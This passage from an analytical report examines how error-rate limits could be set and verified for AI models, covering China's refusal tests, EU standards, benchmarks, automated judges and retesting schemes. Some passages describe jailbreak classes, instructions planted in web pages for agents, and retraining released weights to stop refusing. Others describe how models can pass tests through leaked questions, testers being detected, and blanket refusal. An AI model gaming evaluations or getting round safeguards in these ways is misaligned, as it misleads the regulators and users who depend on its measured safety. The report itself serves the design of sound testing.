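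A bigger weakness is that each limit applies to the average over all risks. A refusal bank can have 500 questions, of which 20 are about promoting terrorism. A model that answers all 20 and refuses the other 480 would pass about 95% of the time, because a random sample of 300 questions would include only about 12 of the 20. It could also pass the 90% test, because the main bank needs only 50 questions on each risk of this kind, or 2.5% of the minimum total. FIDO avoids this problem by applying a limit to each attack class in its tests of fake fingers and masks. A Chinese assessor would need many more questions to do the same, because refusing all 20 would only show that the model's failure rate for that risk is probably below 14%.

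CSET's editor questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A provider that updates its model every few weeks has to either repeat the assessment often or decide that most of its updates are not "important".

### The EU asks providers to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). It sets no minimum level. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the state of the art.

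The European Commission's *Article 15* explains that providers must state their systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. An inspector can easily check that the figures are there. But the provider has some freedom to choose a flattering metric, such as overall accuracy for a detector of rare fraud, which can be high even if the detector misses every case.

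The EU intended technical standards to make "appropriate" more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, including accuracy. It wanted the standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but it also allowed specifications based on processes or methods. A standard on accuracy could therefore fulfil the request without setting an error limit.

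The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025 they adopted an emergency measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets a positive result when national members comment on it, the committee can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

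Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had been published by late October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, so its requirements concern process. An auditor can use it to check how a company manages its testing, but not to determine how many errors a hiring system may make.

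A separate draft, prEN 18229-4, now covers accuracy. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists it in *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project begun on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft's content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". The draft is therefore unlikely to set a numerical limit, because a limit that suits a hiring system would rarely suit a medical device.

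Because of the delay, an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to make the drafting of the standards more transparent.

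None of this work directly covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. The Commission refers providers of these models to a code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Can one limit fit every use?

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why harmonised standards are hard to apply to AI. These standards rely on test methods that give independent laboratories consistent results, but the same model can give different outputs for the same input. A laboratory can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed, hardware and software versions, although the test may then no longer resemble real use. Many providers also don't control all their training data, and frequent updates make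 earlier test results unreliable.

Bisconti and Galisai propose judging reproducibility by whether measured properties stay stable, rather than whether outputs are identical. A laboratory would first measure a model under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions to see how much the result changes. It would report confidence intervals and the variation between runs and between machines.

This handles random outputs well, but a standard would still need to define how much variation is acceptable. Suppose two laboratories each ask a model 300 different questions of a kind it refuses 95% of the time. Their results will differ by at least two percentage points about 30% of the time by chance alone. A rule that treated such a difference as evidence of a bad test would reject many good tests.

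Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they want general standards to specify the methods and separate standards for each sector to set the limits. Their proposal probably reflects experience of the drafting, since StandICT.eu lists a Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, apparently the same person as Bisconti, as a chair in connection with the transparency part of the European framework.

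China's standard shows that a government can set one limit for many uses, but it also supports the European proposal's case for leaving limits to sector standards. The 90% threshold gives the same weight to an answer that promotes terrorism and one that infringes a copyright. It is very lenient for terrorism, and might be too strict for copyright if it applied to copyright alone. The standard does make a small allowance for differences between sectors, by counting inaccurate or unhelpful answers as risks mainly for services such as medicine and finance. Under the European proposal's general standard, though, an inspector could not fail a product for inaccuracy until someone had written the standard for its sector.

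### Grades, methods and records

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades language models instead of passing or failing them. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and another 12,000 prompts for practice. Software judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. Most of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference built from small, openly available models:

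| Grade | Share of answers that violate the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets no pass mark, but a buyer or regulator could require a grade such as "very good". That limit is relative to the reference models, so no one has to decide in advance how safe a model can reasonably be. But if MLCommons replaced the reference models with safer ones, a model could drop from "very good" to "good" with no change in its answers.

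The "excellent" grade requires a violation rate below 0.1%, an absolute limit that 12,000 prompts are enough to test. If the prompts are independent, six or fewer violations would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. At such a low rate, however, the accuracy of the judging software matters as much as the model. If the software wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable answers, a perfect model would appear to have about 24 violations and miss the "excellent" grade.

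AILuminate's prompts are hidden, so providers can't train on them as they could on their own question banks in China. But its grades cover only one kind of error, so a model that refused every prompt would do very well. The Chinese standard would fail that model for refusing ordinary questions.

NIST's 2026 guidance describes how to evaluate models but sets no limit. A January draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark suited to the test's purpose, running it, and reporting the results with their uncertainty. A NIST statistical report from February covers how to calculate that uncertainty. A provider that followed this advice after getting 285 refusals out of 300 in the Chinese test would report a refusal rate of 95% with a confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. Readers could then see that the model's true refusal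 rate might well be below the limit, which they couldn't tell from a result of "compliant" alone.

The international standards bodies have also concentrated on methods and records. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), or TS 42119-2, tells organisations to test AI systems and document the tests according to an existing series of software-testing standards. Organisations first identify risks, rank them by likelihood and severity, and choose tests for the most important ones. For example, if they worry that a model is biased or gives wrong answers, they should test the model itself before testing the whole product. ISO/IEC also considers it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use.

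These are process requirements. The aim of a model test is to check that the model "performs acceptably within the intended context of use", and whoever plans the test has to decide what is acceptable. An organisation may also respond to some risks without testing, for instance by accepting them. An auditor could therefore find complete records of a risk that the organisation identified, considered and accepted, but no measurement of how often the model fails.

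Other parts of the series deal more directly with language models. Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 covers systems that generate text in response to prompts. ISO/IEC describes Part 8 as containing requirements as well as guidance on assessment, so it would be a good place to define a trial and a way of counting refusals. A regulator could then combine these definitions with its own limit.

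## Which parts of an error-rate limit still make sense for an AI model?

A limit such as "no more than one false accept in 10,000" suits a fingerprint reader because five conditions roughly hold:

- People can agree on what counts as one trial.
- The tester can sample from the population of cases that the product will meet in use.
- The tester can find out the ground truth for each case.
- Customers run the product at the operating point that the tester used.
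- One failure costs about as much as another, so it makes sense to count them.

All five are less sound for a language model, but none fails completely. A standards writer can often make a limit workable by specifying it in more detail or applying it to something narrower.

### Can software have an error rate?

Some safety engineers would object to setting any error-rate limit for an AI model, because they don't assign failure rates to software. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as the emergency stop on a factory press. At the strictest of the four levels in its main standard, IEC 61508, a safety function that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. Engineers check this figure using the failure rates of the hardware, because relays and sensors break at random. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes methods of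 development and checking, which get stricter at higher levels.

Standards treat software differently because it doesn't wear out. A program with a bug fails every time it receives certain inputs and never on others. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. On this view, a failure rate of one in 10,000 describes how often the inputs that trigger the bug occur. Permitting such a rate could give a supplier an excuse to leave a known fault in place.

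ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, largely keeps to this view. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC point out that machine learning developers work less from a specification and more from data, and they extend the existing measures against systematic failures to allow for this. They also cover designs in which a supervision function keeps an AI system within safe limits. That is good advice for a machine whose safe limits someone can write down, such as a maximum speed, but it helps less with a chatbot, because nobody has a simple rule that separates safe medical advice from dangerous advice.

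A more direct reply comes from aviation, where the guidelines for software also avoid failure probabilities. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a learned model can have one even though its errors are systematic. A fixed image-recognition model always gives the same answer for the same image, but some images occur more often than others. Its probability of failure is therefore

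P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) *q*(*x*),

where P(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gets it wrong. In Pai's case *q*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. A language model that can answer the same prompt differently has values in between, but the sum works the same way.

This is a good answer to the claim that a rate for software is meaningless, but it doesn't settle the worry about known faults. A standard would have to handle those separately, by requiring the supplier to fix or contain serious failures it learns about, regardless of the measured rate. With a learned model, the supplier would then have to measure the rate again, because retraining to remove one error can introduce others.

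Pai shows how to derive a limit for a model from a limit for the whole system. In the example, a camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs so the system can warn the pilots. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects one in at least six of them. If errors in different images were independent, the model could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and the system would still meet its limit. Pai rounds this down and requires the model to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images.

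However, the 12 images show the same sign moments apart, so the errors are not independent. A model that misses a faded sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the worst case, all 12 images give the same result, and a model that met the 10% requirement would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the system's limit. Pai acknowledges this but says the calculation only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, dependent images. That is fair, but it means the 10% figure can't replace a test of the whole operation. Such a test would need about 15,000 taxi operations without a miss to support the limit at 95% confidence.

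### Which requests?

In Pai's formula, the failure rate depends on both the model and its inputs, so someone has to specify the inputs. Aviation engineers do this by describing the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a sign detector, the description might cover airports, weather and light, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable limits on its intended conditions.

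The EU's fraud rule uses all of a payment provider's real transactions. A large AI company has records of what people ask, so it could similarly test its model on a random sample of real conversations, as far as its privacy commitments allow. That sample would represent the company's existing customers better than any question bank.

An error rate measured in one use of a model may not hold in another. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of conversations about doses of medicine and in 0.01% of all others. If 1% of a general chatbot's conversations are about doses, the overall rate is 0.03%. In a pharmacy's app, where 60% of conversations are about doses, the same model has a rate of 1.2%, forty times as high. The mix of requests also changes over time, and Pai warns that a model's failure rate stays constant only while the distribution of its inputs does.

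A limit for each category of request would carry over better. The pharmacy could weight the 2% figure by its own mix of questions. Similarly, a bank can use a fraud detector's two error rates but not another bank's share of real alerts. This works only if the requests within a category are similar. A rate measured on questions that doctors wrote for a test may not apply to questions from frightened parents.

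### A reply, a conversation or a task?

In the simplest trial of a chatbot, a tester sends one prompt in a new conversation and labels the reply. Two laboratories can easily run this trial in the same way, but it would miss dangerous advice that a user may get only after ten exchanges.

In longer conversations, the rate of harmful replies doesn't determine how many conversations are affected. Suppose that 0.1% of replies are harmful and that every conversation has 20 replies. If no conversation contains more than one harmful reply, 2% of conversations are affected. If the harmful replies all fall in conversations where every reply is harmful, only 0.1% are affected. A supplier could also lower its rate per reply by having the model ask a harmless question before each answer, just as a merchant can lower its dispute ratio by splitting orders into more payments.

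The reply is an even worse unit for measuring an error rate when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a job by using software tools. An agent might take hundreds of steps before it reports back, and one of them could delete a customer's database even if the final report looks good.

It is therefore better to count each conversation as one trial for chat products, and each task as one trial for agents. A single violation at any point fails the trial. When one reply can do all the harm, as with instructions for making a weapon, this gives the same result as counting affected users. A standard would have to state how long the conversations and tasks are, because a one-day task offers more chances to fail than a five-minute one. It would also have to specify how the user behaves in the test, because testers will often use a second model to play the user, and a more persistent one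 will produce more failures.

Testing a whole conversation costs more than testing a single reply, so a budget covers fewer trials. Testers can still use single replies to find weaknesses, as long as nobody presents the resulting error rate as a rate per conversation.

### The settings behind a guess rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, has published figures on how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test because most others reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages models to attempt everything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, covers subjects such as law, health and business. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate and defines it as

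wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of its answers are false.

The results in the table come from the current test page and two 2026 publications by Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November). The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

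| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the difference between 4% and 59% is much too large to be due to chance. The effort setting matters because Gemini 4 Carbon would meet a 5% limit on the guess rate at medium effort but fail it at high effort.

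The strongest reason to think that a model can have a fixed operating point is that its provider can freeze it. The provider can specify a version, an effort setting, a set of tools and standing instructions, and a customer can run exactly that combination. In practice, customers change all of these. Providers may also report results from settings that few customers use. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Read literally, this allows two scores for one model to come from different effort settings. FIDO's single-threshold rule prevents the equivalent in biometrics. A standard for models could require every rate in a claim to come from one stated configuration, and require tests at the most and least demanding settings that customers can choose.

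The choice of questions can matter as much as the settings. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guess rate of 15% for that model. A month later the rate was 4%, so Argon would have gone from exceeding a 10% limit to meeting it. GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Between the two results, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some of the questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new questions are the most likely explanation for Argon's drop, since both of its results are for high effort.

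### Wrong answers and missing answers

A limit on the guess rate alone would also protect users poorly, because the rate is measured only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and there are fewer of those as the model learns more. Suppose one model answers 40% of questions correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest, so it gets 18% of all questions wrong. A second model answers 80% correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest. Its guess rate is twice as high, but it gets only 12% of all questions wrong. A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions would correctly favor the second model.

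Any limit on errors of this kind needs a second limit on abstaining, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a guess rate of zero. The problem also arises in practice, where Artificial Analysis found the third-lowest rate, 8%, in LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. On the earlier set of questions, it found the lowest rate, 1%, in another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, doesn't replace a pair of limits either, because in September it was almost the same for two models that behave very differently. The shares of wrong and missing answers below follow from the published accuracy and guess rates.

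| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 43 |

GPT-6 Astra would be more useful to someone who checks every answer, and Argon would be safer for someone who checks none. A standard for a medical information service might cap wrong answers at 8%, which only Argon would meet. It could then also limit how often the model declines to answer, to keep the service useful.

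Deciding which abstentions are needless is harder than counting wrong answers, because the tester would have to know what the model knows. An easier method is to limit how many questions the model can decline from a separate bank that any adequate model should be able to answer. China's standard similarly limits refusals of ordinary questions to 5%. The tester has to run both banks at the same settings.

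Neither limit would be too strict to meet. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's guess rate at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accuracy had not fallen.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Testers have reliable ground truth for some kinds of model behaviour. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone, or whether a calculation has the right result. But even for short factual questions, Artificial Analysis had to correct its own test. Other questions, such as whether a reply encourages self-harm, require judgement. Testers increasingly leave this to another language model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies.

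Suppose that 0.1% of a model's replies violate the rules, and that an automatic judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies and misses 10% of bad ones. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are bad, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. With 2,088 flags in total, the tester reports a violation rate of about 2.1%, which is about twenty times the true rate. More than 95% of the reported violations are the judge's mistakes.

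If the tester knows the judge's error rates, there is a simple correction. With *d* for the share of bad replies that the judge catches and *f* for the share of good replies that it flags,

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Here that is (2.088% − 2%) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.1%, which is exactly right. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in *f* has a large effect on the answer:

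| Assumed share of good replies flagged | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.33% |
| 1.9% | 0.21% |
| 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 2.1% | −0.01% |

To estimate *f*, the tester needs replies that people have labelled as good. If the judge flags 40 out of 2,000, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.7%. The corrected violation rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%. Estimating *f* to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 7.5 million labelled replies. The judge may also have a different error rate for the next model, for example if that model discusses dangerous subjects at greater length to explain why it won't help.

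A better use of the judge is to decide which replies people should read. In a test of 10,000 replies from this model, the judge would flag about 209. People could check all of these in a few days and would find about nine real violations, which removes the problem with *f*. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies to look for violations the judge missed. If they read 3,000 and found none, the rule of three would imply that at most 0.1% of the unflagged replies are bad. Together, the two checks would support a limit of about 0.3% on the model's violation rate. That is far better than a reported rate of 2.1%, but a limit of 0.1% would still be hard to enforce, even with a fairly good judge and several thousand human labels.

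### Large numbers and unequal harms

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model will fail 100,000 times over a billion conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures are. Being rude to 100,000 people is a nuisance, but advising that many people to take a dangerous dose of a medicine is a disaster. A limit that only counts failures doesn't distinguish between the two.

The obvious way to handle errors of differing severity is to set separate limits for them. The FDA's rules for glucose monitors already do this, with stricter limits on large errors than on small ones. But the most serious failures need the lowest limits, and low limits take many trials to verify. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10 million conversations would take 30 million trials without a failure.

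A very low limit on harm can be tested indirectly if the harm begins with a particular kind of request. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a request for help with a serious crime. If the model helps in 1% of those cases, the overall rate is one in 100 million conversations. No laboratory could measure that rate directly, but it could show that the model helps with fewer than 1% of such requests by testing 300 of them, unrelated to one another, without a failure. A limit on how often the model helps with dangerous requests is therefore much easier to test than a limit on dangerous conversations overall. Calculating the overall rate still requires an estimate of how common the requests are. The method also doesn't work for harms that an ordinary request can set off, such as an agent deleting the wrong files while tidying a disk.

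An average error rate also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to check prescriptions, and each program fails to catch dangerous combinations of medicines on one day in 1,000. If the hospitals use unrelated programs, about one hospital is affected on a typical day, and the others can help. If they all use the same model, a shared blind spot could affect all 1,000 hospitals on one day and none on the other 999, with the same failure rate per hospital.

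Copies of one model also make poor checks on each other. If a model misses 1% of dangerous prescriptions, a second, independent checker with the same miss rate would reduce the combined miss rate to 1 in 10,000. A second copy of the same model might miss nearly the same prescriptions and leave the rate close to 1%. Assuming that the copies fail independently is the same mistake as treating the 12 images of an airport sign as independent. An engineer who wants to claim the lower rate should have to measure how often both checkers fail on the same case. Limits on a rate do little about failures shared across customers, so a standard would need another requirement, such as a duty to tell every customer quickly when one finds a serious fault.

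### When new attacks are cheap

The failures discussed so far were accidents. FIDO handled deliberate attacks by setting a limit for each class of attack. This works partly because making a new kind of mask takes materials, skill and time. But someone attacking a language model needs only new text, and can have another model write thousands of versions of it.

Attacks on language models can be grouped into classes, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules, putting a forbidden request into code, or hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. A standard could set a limit for each class, and developers already publish some of the necessary figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2026, system cards gave success rates for particular collections of attacks, and some showed low rates for a single attempt but much higher rates for attackers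 who could adapt and try many times. A rate that omits the number of attempts is as incomplete as one that omits the effort setting, because small chances of success add up and a program can make hundreds of attempts in minutes.

Limiting the number of attempts helps protect biometric logins, but it protects AI models only partly. A provider can suspend an account that keeps sending attacks, but the attacker can open others. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), an attacker can run the model on a private computer with no limit on attempts, and can also retrain it to stop refusing.

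The bigger weakness of per-class limits is that they cover only the classes someone has thought of. A model could pass in every class and fall to a new method the next day, and an attack that works on one copy will usually work on every other copy with the same settings. The draft international standard for injected video has a rule that suits this situation better because it rates the difficulty of successful attacks. Under such a rule, a language model product would fail if a skilled team found a repeatable attack within a stated budget of time and computing. The budget would have to include automated attack tools, and the result would quickly go out of date as those tools improved.

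Limits per class would still help catch old weaknesses that return. A developer can store every known attack and automatically run them all against each new version. If a class contains 3,000 unrelated attacks and none succeeds, the developer can support a limit of 0.1% for that class, but only for attacks similar to those in the collection.

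## Who should test a model, and how often?

A developer that reruns its stored attacks on each new version of a model is testing itself. That is quick and cheap, but outsiders have to trust the result. The table compares self-testing with four other arrangements, which standards bodies, governments and testing firms have used for protective components:

| Arrangement | Who holds the test data | Who runs the test | What stays fixed | What leads to a new test |
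|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited laboratory, such as FIDO's | Laboratory | Laboratory | Product version, threshold and method | A significant change to the product |
| Open-ended government test, such as NIST's for faces | Government, in secret | Government | Submitted software and images | The developer submits a new version |
| Self-testing, as under China's standard | Provider | Provider | Whatever the provider decides | An important update |
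| Independent product test, such as those by AMTSO's members | Testing firm | Testing firm | Product settings on the day | The firm's own calendar |
| Live results, such as the EU's fraud limit | Provider | Nobody; the provider counts real outcomes | Only the counting rule | The end of each quarter |

All five could work for AI models, but each needs something that is hard to get. An accredited laboratory needs somebody else to write the test, and a certification scheme such as FIDO's to set the pass mark. The accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent and impartial and uses valid methods, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they make few standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for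 measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. These are strong objections to certifying a model as safe in general, but they are weaker for narrow requirements, such as a limit on the number of dangerous questions a model answers. Assessors in China can already count such answers.

When a provider tests its own model, an outsider needs to be able to check the method and repeat part of the test. An independent firm can test a product with little more than a customer's account, even if the provider objects. The firm should use an account that the provider can't recognise, since a provider could give known testers a more careful version. But the firm sees only what customers see, so it can't examine models that a company uses internally.

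### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's programme is free and open to developers worldwide. A developer sends in software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developer never sees. The developer doesn't have to reveal how the software works. As with fingerprints, NIST publishes the results and lets buyers set the limits.

Because the programme has no end date, it shows how quickly a result goes out of date. *State of the Art in Biometrics* (Grother, Ngan and Watson) follows one company's software from 2017 to 2023. At a threshold where the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, the share of genuine matches it missed fell from 28% to less than 0.2%. A buyer in 2023 who relied on the 2017 result would have overestimated the software's miss rate by a factor of at least 140.

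Grother and colleagues also compare three ways to test biometrics. A technology test runs software on stored images. It is cheap, repeatable and large, but leaves out the camera and whatever people do with the result. A scenario test puts volunteers in an imitation of the real setting, which shows how people and cameras interact, but cost usually limits it to a few hundred people. Only an operational test measures how the system performs in actual use, but the tester doesn't know who the impostors are and may never find out.

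Running a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts is a technology test, and hiring people to hold long conversations with it is a scenario test. NIST's method suits technology tests, but it is hard to apply to chatbots. A face matcher is small enough to hand over, so NIST can run it on its own computers and keep the photographs secret. The developer of a leading language model will rarely hand over the weights, so the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A secret test would need a sealed computer that neither side can copy from, a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions, or new questions every time.

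### One model, two scores

A test harness is the software between a model and a test. Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test with the standard harness, but 100% when its developer adapts the harness to it.

The harness may determine, for example, what the model can remember from earlier steps or which tools it can use. If a standard required 80% on this test without naming a harness, the same model would pass with one harness and fail with another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of agents that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

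The right harness depends on the purpose of the requirement. A buyer comparing models needs the same harness for all of them. To test a limit on harmful answers, the tester should use the harness customers get, including any filters. To test a limit on dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious software, the tester should use the best harness an attacker could plausibly build, because a poor one could make a dangerous model look harmless.

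A fixed harness written for this year's models may also limit how well next year's perform. The standard therefore has to identify the harness by version and set dates for revising it. At each revision, the tester should run some older models on both the old and new versions to find out how much of any change in scores comes from the harness.

### When the questions leak

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the web. If a test is public, that text probably includes its questions and answers, whether from the original paper, code repositories or forum posts. Developers can filter out exact copies, but translations and rewordings are harder to find.

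In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems. The model completed the remaining text exactly for about 55% of the problems. It could hardly have guessed the wording, so it must have seen many of the problems in training. It completed none of the problems in a set published after its release.

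If test questions leak, a model that should fail can pass. Suppose a standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, and one model refuses 92% of those it has not seen before. If half the test questions have leaked and the model has learned to refuse every leaked question, it will score about 96%.

A laboratory can look for this by mixing old questions with new ones of the same kind. With 300 of each, this model would answer none of the old questions and about 24 of the new ones, a difference much too large to be chance. The laboratory should then base its verdict only on the new questions. It will also have to replace them regularly with others about as hard.

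Keeping the questions hidden also prevents a provider that fails from checking whether the labels were right. The tester could publish a sample, or retire each set after use and then publish all of it.

### When does an update need a new test?

Certification schemes often base the amount of retesting on the size of the change. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, requires a vendor that changes a certified product to write an impact analysis. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. If the change is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, though it can reuse earlier results for unaffected parts.

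This works when an engineer can tell which parts a change affects. Retraining a language model can alter any of its answers, and a new sentence in its standing instructions may do the same. It would be reasonable to treat every change to the weights as major. For smaller changes, a short test could show whether the model needs the full one.

Suppose the certified version gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts. After each small change, the provider runs 300 unrelated prompts and orders a full test if more than seven answers are harmful. An unchanged model would trigger a full test only about 1% of the time. A model whose rate had risen to 5% would trigger one 98% of the time, but a model whose rate had risen to 2% would do so only about a quarter of the time. Small changes for the worse could therefore add up unnoticed, so the provider should compare each version with the certified version,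 not just the previous one.

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe their planned changes in advance, with the tests and pass marks for each. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI company could do the same for routine updates, although it would have to know in advance what they were.

Frequent full tests give a provider more chances to pass by luck. If a model's error rate is exactly at the limit, a test at 95% confidence passes it 5% of the time. A provider that submits 26 such versions in a year has a 74% chance of passing at least once. A scheme could prevent this by counting earlier failures against a new version unless the provider can show what it fixed.

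Models can be tested on a schedule as well as when a new version appears. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a fixed period from 16 February to 16 March. Scheduled testing covers models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them, or never releases.

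### ETSI's continuous audit

The European standards body ETSI has a method for testing all the time. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, divides the work into six steps, numbered from A0. One of its examples is an assistant for customer support that must not leak personal data. For such an assistant, the steps might go like this:

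1. **A0, scoping.** The company lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply, including those on personal data.
2. **A1, operationalisation.** It turns them into measurements with thresholds, such as the share of replies that contain somebody else's address. Stakeholders review and approve the plan.
3. **A2, gathering evidence.** Software collects logs and other records and takes the measurements.
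4. **A3, analysis.** Software compares the results with the thresholds and flags any that fall outside.
5. **A4, reporting.** The system produces a report with the current conformity status and links to the evidence.
6. **A5, follow-up.** The company fixes the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked.

A new round of testing can start on a schedule, after an update, or after a warning sign such as a drop in performance. Stakeholders have to approve the plan again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

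The company can use the reports for a self-assessment or pass them to an outside assessor. It can also give a certification body direct access to the evidence. The body can then issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which its software could renew or revoke automatically. Under this arrangement, the company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly.

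This fits products that change every few weeks much better than a certificate that lasts three years. But ETSI makes the company responsible for defining the scope, choosing the measurements and maintaining the equipment that takes them. If a measurement is badly chosen, auditing it automatically will produce a long record of conformity but little useful evidence about the product. The approval in step A1 is therefore the most important safeguard, and a regulator could strengthen it by setting the measurements and thresholds itself.

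Those thresholds also have to allow for repeated testing. If a conforming system has a 5% chance of failing on any one day, it will fail on about 18 days a year. A certificate would be worthless if software revoked it after one bad day, or if it survived any number of them. The EU's fraud rule addresses this by taking effect only after a second bad quarter.

ETSI acknowledges that the EU's AI Act does not require continuous auditing, but expects future harmonised standards to do so.

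### Assessors inside the company

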